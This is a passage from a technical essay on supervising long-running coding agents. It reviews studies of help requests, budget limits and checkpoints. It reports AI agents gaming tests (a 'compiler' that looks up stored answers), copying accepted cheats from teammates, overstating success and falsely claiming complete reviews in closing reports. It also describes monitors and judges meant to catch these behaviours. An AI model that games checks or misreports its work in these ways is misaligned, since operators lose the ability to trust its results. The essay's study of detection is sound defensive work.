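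A missing package was an exception, as the eight models asked for help only twice in total. Carrying on without help may sometimes have been reasonable in those runs. In a later test on other tasks, Qwen3-Coder-30B fixed 46 of 100 bugs with a package missing and never asked for help.

### Handing over too early

The tool also led to ten premature handovers, nine by GPT-5.6 Terra and one by Kimi. All ten happened when the sandbox failed for two calls and would then have recovered. The agents handed over without a patch, so none of these runs fixed the bug.

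That is 1.2% of the 816 runs with this fault, which is small compared with the fall in exhausted budgets. The tradeoff looks worse for Terra alone. Terra had never run out of steps without the tool, so the tool saved it only about nine calls per blocked run, and with it Terra gave up on 9% of the temporary sandbox failures.

In all ten cases, the agent first encountered the error in its file-editing tool. Terra handed over in nine of the 15 runs that began this way, and in none of the 87 where the error first appeared in the command shell. Terra may have treated the error as meaning it could no longer edit files, but the runs weren't assigned at random, so other differences could explain the pattern. In 14 runs, Terra or Kimi continued after encountering the same error in the editor. All 14 runs produced a patch, and eight passed the hidden tests. In ten of the 14 runs, the agent switched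 to the shell and never used the editor again, so a useful instruction would be to try another permitted method before asking for help.

### A reminder for an agent that doesn't ask

For the Qwen model that ignored the tool, Chen and colleagues added a reminder to the harness. A rule-based monitor looked for related failures, such as a denied edit, a listing that showed another account owned the file, and a refused attempt to change the file's permissions. It then showed the agent these observations with their step numbers, prompted it to consider what work was still possible, and offered a request form with the errors and attempted commands already filled in. The agent could still choose to continue.

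The test used 102 new tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each with five lasting faults, for 510 pairs of runs. If the agent asked for help, a script acting as the operator removed the fault and let the agent resume with its saved patch and remaining steps.

With the reminder, requests for help rose from 16.3% to 42.5% of runs, and completed repairs rose from 7.6% to 21.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from runs in which the agent couldn't change or couldn't read source files. The reminder never appeared after the agent lost the sandbox, because repeated connection errors alone don't show whether an outage is lasting or temporary.

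The extra repairs required more work from the operator. The script intervened 217 times with the reminder and 83 times without it, and about half of the restored runs in each group ended in a repair. If each intervention takes ten minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour, as in the overnight example, the 134 additional interventions cost about $19 for each of the 72 additional repairs. An engineer who values a repair at $40 would find that worthwhile, before accounting for any disruption from being woken up.

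The monitor issued no reminders in 298 runs without a fault, so false alarms were not a problem in this test. The success rate in those runs was 50.3% with the ordinary harness and 49.0% with the modified one. The reminder can't have caused this gap because it never appeared, but the sample was too small to meet the researchers' preset standard for ruling out a drop in the success rate. They tested only one model. They also tested the reminder and the pre-filled form only together, so an operator can't tell whether a reminder alone would be enough.

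### Questions about missing information

An agent may have every permission it needs and still be blocked because nobody has told it what the program should do. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or obscured three to five essential details, or made them contradictory, in each of 300 tasks. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, a language model that answered only questions aimed at one of these gaps. The benchmark scores the questions by

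2PR / (P + R)

P is the share of questions that target a real gap, and R is the share of gaps the agent asks about. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking fifty questions has an R of 80% but a P of 8%, so it scores 14.5%. The penalty for needless questions matters in an overnight run, where each one may wake someone.

In the April 2026 paper, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks when they had all the information, but only 4% to 24% when they had to decide what to ask. Those figures are now out of date. In early December, the leaderboard on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 32.3, its successor GPT-6.1 Sol at 62.3, and Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3. Chen and colleagues included GPT-5.6 Sol among the eight models in ImpasseBench but didn't test newer agents, which may handle blocked runs better too.

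Settling questions before the run starts would spare the operator some interruptions. In *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), agents built new software for simulated clients in 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs. The agents had to ask all their questions before they began coding, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, delivered software that passed every test in 67 tasks. The real conversations behind those jobs also suggest that many questions can be settled early. On average, 69.2% of the requirements missing from a client's first request came up in the first quarter of the recorded exchange, although the timestamps don't show when coding began.

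But some gaps become visible only after work begins. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of a database task but no access to the database, it asked about 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it could explore the database. The two results are compatible, because a client can say in advance what they want from new software, but an agent may have to look inside an existing database to notice that a definition is missing. An operator should answer the foreseeable questions first and give the agent a way to ask others later.

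### How useful the requests were

A clear request is better than an unexplained stop. In 17.8% of the *AgentAbstain* runs where the agent should have refused or asked, it did not take the harmful action but left the user no clear message. Chen and colleagues therefore examined the content of the requests in ImpasseBench. GPT-5.6 Terra rated 3,149 of them, given only the task description and the request, with the name of the model that wrote it withheld.

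It judged that 74.1% of the requests contained enough information for the recipient to act and that the rest needed clarification. Nearly all the requests named the fault (99.7%), the help needed and the condition for resuming. But 35.7% left out some of what the agent had finished, what remained or what it had tested. An operator who restores access after such a request has to reread the trajectory to find out whether a half-finished change is safe to build on.

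Kimi asked for help more often than Qwen3-Coder-30B, but a smaller share of its requests were sufficient. Kimi sent a request in 82% of its blocked runs, and 52.7% of those requests were sufficient. Qwen sent one in 20% of its blocked runs, and 86.9% were sufficient. Overall, Kimi produced a sufficient request in 43% of its blocked runs and Qwen in 17%.

These ratings need some caution because a model, Terra, made them, and nobody measured its agreement with human readers. Terra was also one of the eight models studied, and its own requests were rated highest, with 92.1% judged sufficient. The rating also didn't test whether the requests were true. The reminder experiment used a stricter check. Quoted errors and claimed attempts also had to match the trajectory, and the agent had to be ready for outside help. None of Qwen's 83 requests without the reminder passed, while 108 of its 217 with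 the reminder did. The tasks differed, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, but a request can evidently read well and still fail a check against the trajectory.

### What a good request contains

The form in ImpasseBench suits a technical fault with one obvious remedy, but in many requests the operator must choose between remedies. For these, Jarmak (2026) describes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* what her own group of agents must include. Each request must state the outcome at stake, a question the operator can answer in one line, the options, a recommendation, and why the system can't decide for itself. It must also name an owner with the authority to refuse and state what must not continue while the request is pending. Jarmak says she hasn't measured the benefit of this practice.

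Suppose the agent in the overnight run finds that the remaining slow tests all use a billing database it can't open. A request that combines her list with the progress report missing from so many ImpasseBench requests might read:

| Part of the request | Example |
|---|---|
| Outcome at stake | The suite takes 7 minutes 10 seconds and probably can't get below six minutes without changes to the billing tests. |
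| Question | May the agent read a copy of the billing test database? |
| Options | Allow access to a copy; leave the billing tests alone and accept about seven minutes; end the run. |
| Recommendation | Allow access to a copy. |
| Why the agent can't decide | Its account has no access, and only the engineer may grant it. |
| What must not continue | Changes to the billing tests, and attempts to reach the database another way. |
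| Progress | Three changes kept and all 900 tests passing; one further idea untested. |
| Condition for resuming | The agent's account can open the copy. |

The engineer can answer this in a few seconds from a phone. "The database is unavailable, please advise" describes the same fault, but the engineer has to work out the choices.

The statement of what must wait also determines how much of the run has to pause. If the agent keeps working on the disputed part, a refusal may arrive too late to prevent the damage. If the whole run stops, one question at two in the morning leaves the agent idle for the rest of the night, which Karpathy's order never to stop was meant to avoid. In the example, the agent can leave the billing tests alone and continue with the rest of the suite.

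*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) describes another way to handle an absent operator. The agent sends a question with fixed options and a default that takes effect if nobody answers in time. The default should be something the operator can easily undo, such as leaving the billing tests as they are. Access to the database would be a poor default because, if nobody answered, the agent would gain a permission it couldn't grant itself.

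If the engineer doesn't approve access until seven in the morning, the agent may already have changed the code the request was based on. Jarmak therefore asks designers to specify how the system rejects stale approvals. She would also interrupt engineers only for suspected wrong decisions and questions of scope or trust, not for passing runs or routine maintenance, so that they don't learn to ignore the messages.

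## Experiments on scores that rise without real progress

If engineers get messages only when something may be wrong, as Jarmak advises, they hear nothing about a run that seems to be going well. That is safe only if a rising score means better work. Noise alone can raise a best score, but the experiments here concern a harder problem, code that really passes the visible checks and still doesn't do the job.

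### Passing the tests without building the program

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, asked agents to write 30 programs, from a small parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. Each agent received a specification and a set of visible tests, each covering one feature. A held-out set then used the same features together. For a database, the visible tests check joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups separately, while a held-out test needs all three in one query. The specification already requires such combinations, and a reference program passes both sets. The measure is the gap

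Δ = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

Most agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's average gap between visible and hidden test scores was 43 to 48 points. Larger programs tended to have larger gaps. The 90th-percentile gap rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, although program size explained only a fifth of the variation. The models included GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, which are now old. Stronger models had smaller gaps, so the gaps may be smaller for current models.

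The most extreme case was a C compiler. Codex wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. Later in the same run, it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" looked up each test program in the table and produced code that printed the stored answer. This version passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, and the search program chose it because its visible score was higher. On an operator's screen, the change would have looked like a large improvement.

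Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents wrote each feature as a separate piece that didn't work with the others. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones, because its grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap between visible and held-out scores reward hacking, but some of it may just be due to the difficulty of combining features, so the gap is better read as a measure of how much the visible score overstates how well the program works. The cause still matters to the operator, who should discard a table of stored answers but might pay for more work on an unfinished database.

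Human supervision didn't remove the gap either. Claude Opus 4.6 had written another C compiler, of 186,000 lines, under continuous supervision, and it passed the whole public test suite used in its development. On SpecBench it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all the difference came from invalid programs that it should have refused. The development suite contained only valid programs, so holding back a random part of it would have revealed nothing. **Held-out tests need to cover kinds of use that the visible tests leave out.**

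### Why more cycles and more tests may not help

Zhao and colleagues ran their agents in three kinds of outer loop: one modeled on Huntley's Ralph, one modeled on Karpathy's autoresearch, and one that searched several branches. None of them closed the gap. Codex had its largest gap with the autoresearch loop, while a different agent did worst with the branching search. The typical gap stayed above zero at every step, and the worst gaps often grew as the search continued.

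Adding visible tests that each combined several features had mixed results. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. More tests help if the agent could have built the right thing but had no signal to do so.

An earlier study by the same team, reprinted in the paper's appendix, followed loops for 100 steps. In 43 of the tasks, agents sped up small programs for graphics chips. The visible measure was how fast each program ran alone, and the hidden measure was how fast a whole model trained with it installed. At step 10, the share of tasks that improved on the visible measure was 26.4 percentage points higher than the share that improved on the hidden one. By step 100, the difference was 57.8 points. The difference isn't necessarily all due to cheating, since a program's speedup can be real but the program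 may take up too little of the training time to matter.

The team also had agents review their own history for signs of reward hacking. When each new best score triggered a review, the share of misleading improvements on the graphics tasks fell from 78.5% to 59.1%. On a set of contest problems, the same reviews raised the share from 44.1% to 64.8%, so an operator shouldn't rely on the agent to audit itself.

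### How one accepted cheat spreads

A misleading score can also change what other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, with the design and analysis fixed beforehand. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of test inputs and told the agent to report a task it couldn't complete, so any agent that made the faulty test pass had cheated.

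When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of one another's submissions. Of those who saw there that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but GPT-4.1 responded similarly, with its cheating rate rising from 9% to 86% after a single accepted cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 runs.

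That difference between models may not hold elsewhere. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) also found that cheating spreads between agents through code, shared memory and written plans. In the paper's tests, the older Claude Opus 4.7 often copied the cheating, and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

Rejecting a cheat gave only limited protection against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. In another, adding a line that said an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

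Vaid offers two explanations, and his results fit both. The first is that agents treat an "accepted" label as permission, which is why they copied identical code more often with the label than without it. The second is that the record showed agents how to pass the faulty test. Honest solutions all failed it, and the cheat was an example of code that passed, whatever its label.

Agents can take a single sentence as permission to cheat, even without an example of cheating. Among agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated after reading one sentence that said code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 in teams with an empty record and no such sentence. Operators often word a coding loop's goal in nearly the same way, so an operator who writes "stop when all tests pass" should also write that an honest report of a faulty test is an acceptable way to end the run.

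These experiments probably exaggerate the risk in ordinary work, because the tests were impossible to pass honestly and most of the first cheats were planted. But a loop can end up in a similar situation once it runs out of honest improvements.

### What later cycles inherit

A single agent running in a loop also builds on its own earlier work. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. A loop that keeps a cheating change puts its next cycle in much the same position, because the code stays in the project and the improved score still marks it as accepted, even after the conversation is cleared.

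Notes alone passed on much less of the tendency to cheat than the full conversation did. When agents continued to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the rates were 39% if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if it had not. This favors starting a new session between unrelated tasks, but it is little evidence about the usual coding loop, where a new session returns to the same problem and files.

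Keeping a record of failures could also backfire, because a detailed note about a rejected cheat from the overnight run shows the next cycle how to repeat it. The operator could have the notes include the reason for the rejection but not the code. Nobody has tested whether this works, and Vaid lists removing rejected cheats as a question for future research.

For loops with several agents, the timing of a check matters most. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each, and let every agent see the code of six neighbors. No code was labeled accepted. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% to 30% within three more rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment with small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning about an unlabeled cheat, but 82% did after the same warning about a cheat already accepted.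 An operator with parallel agents should therefore run the held-out check before one agent's change reaches the others, because by morning the cheat would already have spread.

### What a good score leaves out

A sound held-out score shows that a gain carries over to new cases, but two programs with similar scores can differ greatly in how hard they are to maintain. *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* tested whether a short statement of values in the agent's instructions changes what it builds. The six tasks included packing circles into a square, matching product listings and playing 2048. Claude Opus 5, working in Claude Code, did ten runs of 15 cycles for each set of values on each task. Each cycle began a fresh session, and only work committed to Git carried over. Held-out scores for every cycle were computed only after the run, so they couldn't influence the agent.

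One statement, "openness," favored bold rewrites over safe adjustments. Another, "conservation," favored the smallest and best-verified step. Across all tasks, the chance that an openness run beat a run without stated values, minus the chance of the reverse, was 0.38. For conservation, it was −0.27. A contest problem that asks for the best polygon around a set of points showed the clearest contrast:

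| Stated values | Mean held-out score | Mean lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 1,771 |
| None | 550,220 | 949 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 395 |

Agents given openness as a value scored 4% higher than agents given no values, but wrote nearly twice as much code. No search method used in the openness solutions was the main method in any conservation solution. Model reviewers rated the openness code as less maintainable on average, though the ratings overlapped. An operator who sees only the score would miss the differences in code size, method and maintainability until review.

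The evidence is stronger for the code than for the scores. Openness had the best average on five tasks but was significantly better than no values on only two, and the researchers didn't adjust for multiple comparisons. On the 2048 task, a control text about birdsong and the weather did significantly worse than no text, which is a reason to be careful with any single-task result.

When the researchers let agents revise their values on the polygon problem, the average for openness fell to 557,242 and the average for conservation rose to 536,851. The value statements grew to several times their original length and became specific to the task. An operator who asks for cautious changes in the evening may therefore find the agents following a different instruction by morning.

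Every run had a rule against passing a check by weakening it, and the harness restored that rule every cycle. This is sensible, but the experiment had no runs without the rule, so it can't show how much cheating the rule prevented.

### A floor for every kept change

A loop may also raise its target score by damaging something else. Guo, Patir and colleagues (2026), in *PRECEPT*, faced this problem in a loop that revises a library of security principles for a coding agent. Code that refuses all input is secure but useless. They therefore required every revised agent to satisfy

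P(revised agent) ≥ P(original agent) − 3 points

P is the share of tasks on which the agent's code passes the ordinary functional tests. Comparing each version with the original prevents small losses from adding up. Suppose each of ten changes lowers P by one point. If the operator compares each version only with the one before, all ten changes pass and the agent ends up ten points worse. The fourth change fails if the operator compares it with the original.

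Both versions also need fresh runs. A change usually follows runs that went badly, some of them by chance, so the next runs tend to look better even if the change had no effect. In a calibration test, Guo and colleagues accepted changes that had no effect 68% of the time when they reused the runs that had prompted the changes, and 12% of the time when they used fresh runs.

On new tasks of the same kind, the share of working code that was also secure rose from about 80% to at least 97%, and the agents produced working code as often as before. The floor contributed little to this result, because it never rejected a change that the other rules would have accepted. On a second set of tasks, mostly in other programming languages, the libraries reduced working code by more than three points, a loss that a floor can prevent only on the kinds of task where the operator measures it.

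The test is also more lenient than the formula suggests. It rejects a change only if

m + 1.645 × SE < −3

where m is the measured change in points and SE is its standard error. With a standard error of 2 points, a measured loss of 6 still passes. A stricter operator could keep a change only if m − 1.645 × SE is above −3, but that takes a lot of testing. If a fifth of tasks change their result between two runs, an agent with no measured loss needs about 600 tasks to pass. With a margin of ten points, about 55 are enough.

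That is practical for an occasional edit to an agent's instructions, but not for every code change. For code, the operator can apply the same idea to a few essential behaviors. In the overnight run, every kept version of the test suite should still fail on all twelve broken copies of the program.

### Which signals would expose a misleading score

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three signals: results on held-back tests, changes to the test files, and language models' judgments of the final code. Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI worked on 154 contest problems in folders where they could edit the tests, with up to ten tests per problem held back.

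The held-out tests flagged a few honest solutions that had missed one unusual case. They also passed three of Claude Code's shortcuts that didn't solve the general problem, probably because they were a random sample of the same collection as the visible ones. The file alarm found one altered test script and six deletions, all by Gemini, and the submitted solution was correct every time. The judges did best. On problems with clear rules, GPT-5 as a judge wrongly flagged one solution and had no known misses. But the comparison rests on 12 confirmed cases, and people mostly reviewed code that had already been flagged, so a cheat that every method missed would not have been counted.

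Other experiments support using a judge that reads the code. Vaid's reviewer approved only one cheat, even though it was the same model as the agents it reviewed. Hu and colleagues found that review reduced the number of cheats delivered, but separate reviewers also rejected some genuine solutions. An evaluator that reads only the conversation, like the one in Claude Code, may never see the code.

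A program can also search for special-case code. Vaid used one to flag solutions that named particular test inputs. At first, 78% of its flags were correct, and after a revision more than 99% were. The solutions were short programs, and searching a large project would be harder. Counting lines can't replace this kind of search, because the table of stored answers in SpecBench was less than half as long as the real compiler.

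| Signal | Support in these experiments | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out score beside the visible one | Strong, across several kinds of task | Misses whatever both sets of tests omit |
| Independent judge that reads the code | Good, but from short problems | Rejects some genuine work |
| Special-case code | Good on short problems | Untested on large projects |
| Edits to tests or scoring code | Plausible, with one altered script found | Many edits are harmless |
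| Fall below the original on ordinary tasks | Plausible, since the floor never decided a case | Needs many tasks |
| Sudden jump in the visible score | Plausible, from the compiler case | Real breakthroughs also cause jumps |
| The agent's review of its own work | Mixed, with better and worse results | Depends on the agent under suspicion |

Which edits should trigger an alarm also depends on the task. In the overnight run, the agent has to edit the tests to make them faster, so an alarm for every edited test would go off constantly. An edit to the timing script should trigger an alarm because no part of the task requires one. A useful line in the log might read "cycle 12: 6 minutes 20 seconds, 900 tests passing, 9 of 12 broken copies caught, timing script unchanged." The three missed copies are a reason to pause the run, even though the time and the 900 passing tests look like progress.

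## What to finish, keep and report in the final cycle

A warning about missed copies is useful in cycle 12 because the agent can repair the tests in cycle 13, but after the last cycle it has no chance to repair what it left. If it stops halfway through a change, the change stays unfinished until the engineer arrives or a new session starts, and whoever continues the work may build on it without noticing. In the last cycle, the agent should therefore start nothing new and should leave a working version with an accurate account of its condition.

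A run that succeeds or stalls usually has money left for the wrap-up. A run that exhausts its budget may not, so the operator has to plan for it in advance.

### How Codex ends a goal that runs out of tokens

*Codex /goal Implementation*, by the developer patleeman (2026), traces the procedure through the code that OpenAI added in April 2026:

1. After each tool call, the harness adds the tokens and time used since the last count to the goal's total.
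2. If the total has reached the budget, the same database write changes the goal's status from active to budget-limited.
3. The harness inserts a message into the current turn. It does so only once, and not at all if the agent has just marked the goal complete.
4. The agent wraps up and ends its turn. The harness starts no further turn, because the goal is no longer active.

The message comes from a template called `budget_limit.md` in OpenAI's repository, which Willison pointed out on the day `/goal` appeared. The template repeats the objective and lists the time spent, the tokens used and the budget. It instructs the agent to start no new substantive work and to end the turn soon with a summary of useful progress, the remaining work or blockers, and a clear next step. It also instructs the agent not to mark the goal complete unless it is.

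Those instructions are sensible, but they don't tell the agent to report which version to keep, which checks it skipped or what is still running. They also arrive after the budget is used up, so the wrap-up goes over it, and "soon" doesn't limit by how much. Vaughan calls goal budgets advisory and warns that a fast model can overshoot before the message arrives.

### Soft stops and hard cut-offs

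Codex also offers a stricter limit, the rollout budget, which is off by default. It is a single token allowance that the main agent shares with all its subagents. Once they have used it up, the harness aborts their turns. rka-oai (2026), in *[codex] abort turns when rollout budgets expire (token budget 3/3)*, calls this a soft boundary because an agent can finish the response it is producing. It is still a hard cut-off for the operator, since an aborted turn leaves no room for a report. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets*, adds that the agent writes any pending files before it stops. The code change guarantees only a finished response, so it would be unwise to rely on those files being written.

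A soft stop depends on the agent obeying, and an agent that tries one last fix keeps spending money. A hard cut-off puts the work at risk instead, because it can leave a file half edited and a test server running, with no explanation of either.

Cutting a run off can also lower the quality of its output, though less often than one might expect. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had a fixed budget to turn a language model's abilities into a cheaper program. In 39 of 60 runs, the agent submitted its work before the money ran out. Without the cut-off, some agents produced much better programs, but the extra spending generally didn't make the programs match the underlying model.

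An operator can use both limits, with a soft stop that leaves enough for the wrap-up and a hard cut-off at the amount the run must never exceed.

### How much to hold back

Let B be the remaining budget, C the cost of the most expensive cycle that is at all likely, and W the cost of wrapping up. A new working cycle may start only if

B ≥ C + W

In the worst case, a cycle uses C tokens and leaves B − C of the remaining budget, which must still cover the wrap-up, W. If a cycle can use 600,000 tokens and the wrap-up takes 150,000, the loop needs at least 750,000 tokens left to start another cycle. With 800,000 left, it can run another cycle and still have at least 200,000 afterwards. With 700,000 left, another cycle could leave only 100,000, so the harness should go straight to the wrap-up.

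If the threshold is based on the average cycle instead of the one that used the most tokens, a run can start a cycle it doesn't have enough tokens to finish. With an average of 300,000 tokens, the threshold falls to 450,000. A cycle that needs 600,000 tokens can then start with 500,000 left and run out before finishing.

A run that stops with just under 750,000 tokens left uses 150,000 on the wrap-up and leaves almost 600,000 unused. Vaughan recommends 2 to 10 million tokens for a large migration, so the unused part could be about 6% to 30% of the budget. An operator with a small budget should make the cycles smaller. It also helps if the harness can interrupt a cycle once only W remains, as in Bhardwaj and colleagues' design, which enforces the budget during attempts. The wrap-up is then safe even if C was too low, and at most the interrupted cycle is lost.

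Agents that work in parallel need a shared reserve. If four agents each start a cycle when 750,000 tokens are left in total, they could together spend 2.4 million. For n agents that start at the same time, the condition becomes B ≥ nC + W, which requires at least 2.55 million tokens in this example. If they start at different times, the harness has to set aside C for each agent before that agent begins.

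W is hard to estimate from ordinary runs because agents normally do very little wrapping up. Cim and colleagues found that wrap-up, which they defined as removing temporary files and submitting the answer, took 6% to 12% of the steps after a correct patch, or roughly one to five steps. A proper handover takes more, so the operator could have the agent rehearse one early in the run, record the resources it uses, and add a margin because the conversation will be longer at the end.

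The same condition applies to money and time. Suppose a cycle of the overnight run can cost up to $4 and the wrap-up up to $1. At least $5 of the $50 must then remain when the last working cycle starts. If the engineer returns at seven, and a cycle and the final checks can each take up to 45 minutes, that cycle must also start by half past five.

### The last version and the best checked version

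By default, a run leaves behind the agent's last version of the code, which may be the wrong one to keep. *Coherence Collapse* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,758 recorded runs with the reference patch for each task. In the SWE-agent harness, 914 runs on SWE-bench Verified edited the right functions but still ended with a wrong patch. The researchers judged that in 39.7% of these runs, the agent had abandoned or damaged its own earlier progress.

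That percentage comes from rules about overlapping text and repeated edits, so it doesn't prove that the lost versions worked. Cases with firm evidence are much rarer. In 97 runs, the agent wrote an edit that shared more than half of its text with the reference patch, then later damaged that edit. In 30 of those runs, the earlier edit matched the reference exactly or nearly, including five in which it was identical. Kim and colleagues resubmitted the five identical patches, and all of them passed the full test suite. The direct tests by Cim and colleagues are a better guide to the size of the loss. They found that 1% to 8% of runs permanently broke a correct patch.

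Kim and colleagues propose freezing an edit once it passes the existing tests. However, they chose their five patches with access to the reference, which an operator doesn't have. Passing the existing tests is a fallible substitute, since about 30% of the patches in *Done, But Still Working* failed hidden tests at the point when they passed the existing ones.

The last version may also be one that nobody has run, because any edit after the last check, even a tidy-up, creates an unchecked version. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output in both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

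The remedy is to save every version with its scores and choose among them at the end. Saving needn't disturb the agent. Cim and colleagues used a temporary Git index, which left the agent's files unchanged.

Suppose the harness in the overnight run tests the twelve broken copies only in the final cycle, to save time. It might find this:

| Saved version | Median time | Tests passing | Broken copies caught |
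|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle 31 | 6 min 24 s | 900 | 12 of 12 |
| Cycle 34 | 6 min 12 s | 900 | 12 of 12 |
| Cycle 37 (last) | 6 min 3 s | 900 | 9 of 12 |

Cycle 34 should rank above the last version, even though the last version has the best visible score. When there are many saved versions, the harness doesn't have to test them all. If a fault persists once it has appeared, the harness can repeatedly test the middle of the remaining range and find the last sound version before cycle 37 in at most six checks. But agents sometimes repair what they broke, so the harness might miss a later sound version.

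The order of the work matters too:

1. Save the current files on a separate branch, including unfinished changes.
2. Stop any background work that could still alter the project.
3. Run the held-out check on the best few versions.
4. Restore the best one that passes.
5. Run the checks again on the restored version.
6. Write the report.

The fifth step is useful because restoring the code doesn't restore everything around it. A database, an installed package or the agent's notes may still match cycle 37. The repeat also gives a fresh timing, which matters because the best of several noisy scores tends to overstate the code's true performance.

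### How accurate closing reports are

Most of what an operator learns from the final cycle comes from the agent's own report. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports from real conversations between developers and agents against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 (37%). In one case, an agent reported that a change would create the missing database tables. The agent did make the change, but the new routine discarded every command it was meant to run, and the developer found out only when the same errors came back.

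Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that agents conceded were wrong after a user challenged them. The most common fault was overstated success, which accounted for 69% of the claims. Errors that no user noticed might be of other kinds. Resolving a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 more messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the user spent reading and thinking.

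In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents' closing claims under controlled conditions. Twelve models reviewed sets of files small enough to fit in their context windows, and the prompt asked them to report how they had scoped the review. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen a single line unique to it. Even by that standard, agents skipped at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. Agents claimed the review was complete in 53% of those incomplete runs, didn't mention the gap in 27%, and admitted it in only 20%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had opened every file.

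The models misreported incomplete reviews in different ways. Claude Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it falsely claimed full coverage in 36 of its 61 incomplete reviews. Grok-4.6 did so in only eight of 82, but in another 54 it didn't mention the gap. An operator who looks only for false statements would miss most of Grok's misleading reports. These were file reviews, so the rates may differ for a loop that writes code and runs tests.

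Final reports that admit problems seem more reliable than those that claim completion. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted partial work or failure. The sample is small, but it suggests checking claims of completion first. Reports that admit problems can still be inaccurate or incomplete. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had scored zero in every round, although its own record showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them. It also left out four tasks that had got worse.

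The safest response is to have a script record the version, the test results and the changed files, so that the agent has to explain only what it tried and what it would do next. A second model can then check the explanation. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim with the trajectory, and it scored 93% on a measure that counts both missed unfaithful claims and false alarms. The same model scored about 13 points less when it was only asked to look for unfaithful claims. Both methods had the same records, so the difference came from telling the model what kinds of claim to check and how.

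### Whether to tell the agent that the end is near

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have compared coding agents that were told they were in their last cycle with agents that weren't. The closest evidence is about how models react to a shrinking token allowance.

*Lost in Context* (2026) studied "context anxiety", in which a model expects to run out of room and gives up on a problem it could have solved. Models that showed it overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. A countdown could therefore make one agent quit early while another starts a job too big to finish.

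A precise rule seems to help an agent more than a vague warning that space is short. *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026) let models decide when to compact their context, or replace a long conversation with a shorter version. When the instructions said to consider this only at 85% of the allowance, most models waited until they were close to that point. Without that instruction, Kimi first compacted at a median of 29% of a 128,000-token allowance, down from about 84%, and Opus at 16%. GPT was less sensitive to the instruction. This evidence is indirect, since compacting isn't the same as stopping.

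The argument for telling an agent when its run will end is that otherwise it can't leave room for a final report and may begin a large refactoring with one cycle left. Codex's harness does this by showing the agent the remaining budget at each automatic turn. OpenAI evidently sees a danger too, since it uses the same message to warn the agent not to mark a goal complete merely because the budget is nearly gone.

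An agent told that a cycle is its last may rush, skip checks or overstate what it has finished. It might also take a shortcut to raise the score, such as weakening the slow tests. This is a guess, but a single sentence about which code would be accepted led many of Vaid's agents to cheat, so the wording of a last-chance message deserves some care.

The harness can also narrow the work without telling the agent anything. Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Spend Less, Reason Better*, did this for agents that answer questions by searching for information. Their program chooses which line of search to extend, with a weight of

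V^(1/r)

for each option. V is the option's estimated value and r is the share of the budget that remains. With two options valued at 0.8 and 0.6, the better one gets 57% of the choices at the start and about 95% when a tenth of the budget is left. The method beat parallel attempts that had four times its resources. Nobody seems to have tried it in a coding loop, where it would mean spending the last cycles on the most promising ideas.

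It seems best for the harness to hold the reserve and tell the agent only when the wrap-up begins. The agent then works without a countdown and learns that the work is over when there is nothing left to rush. The main drawback is that the agent may, in its last working cycle, start something it can't finish. Saved versions limit how much is lost, as do working in checkpoints and keeping a short progress log, both of which OpenAI recommends.

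### A model handover report

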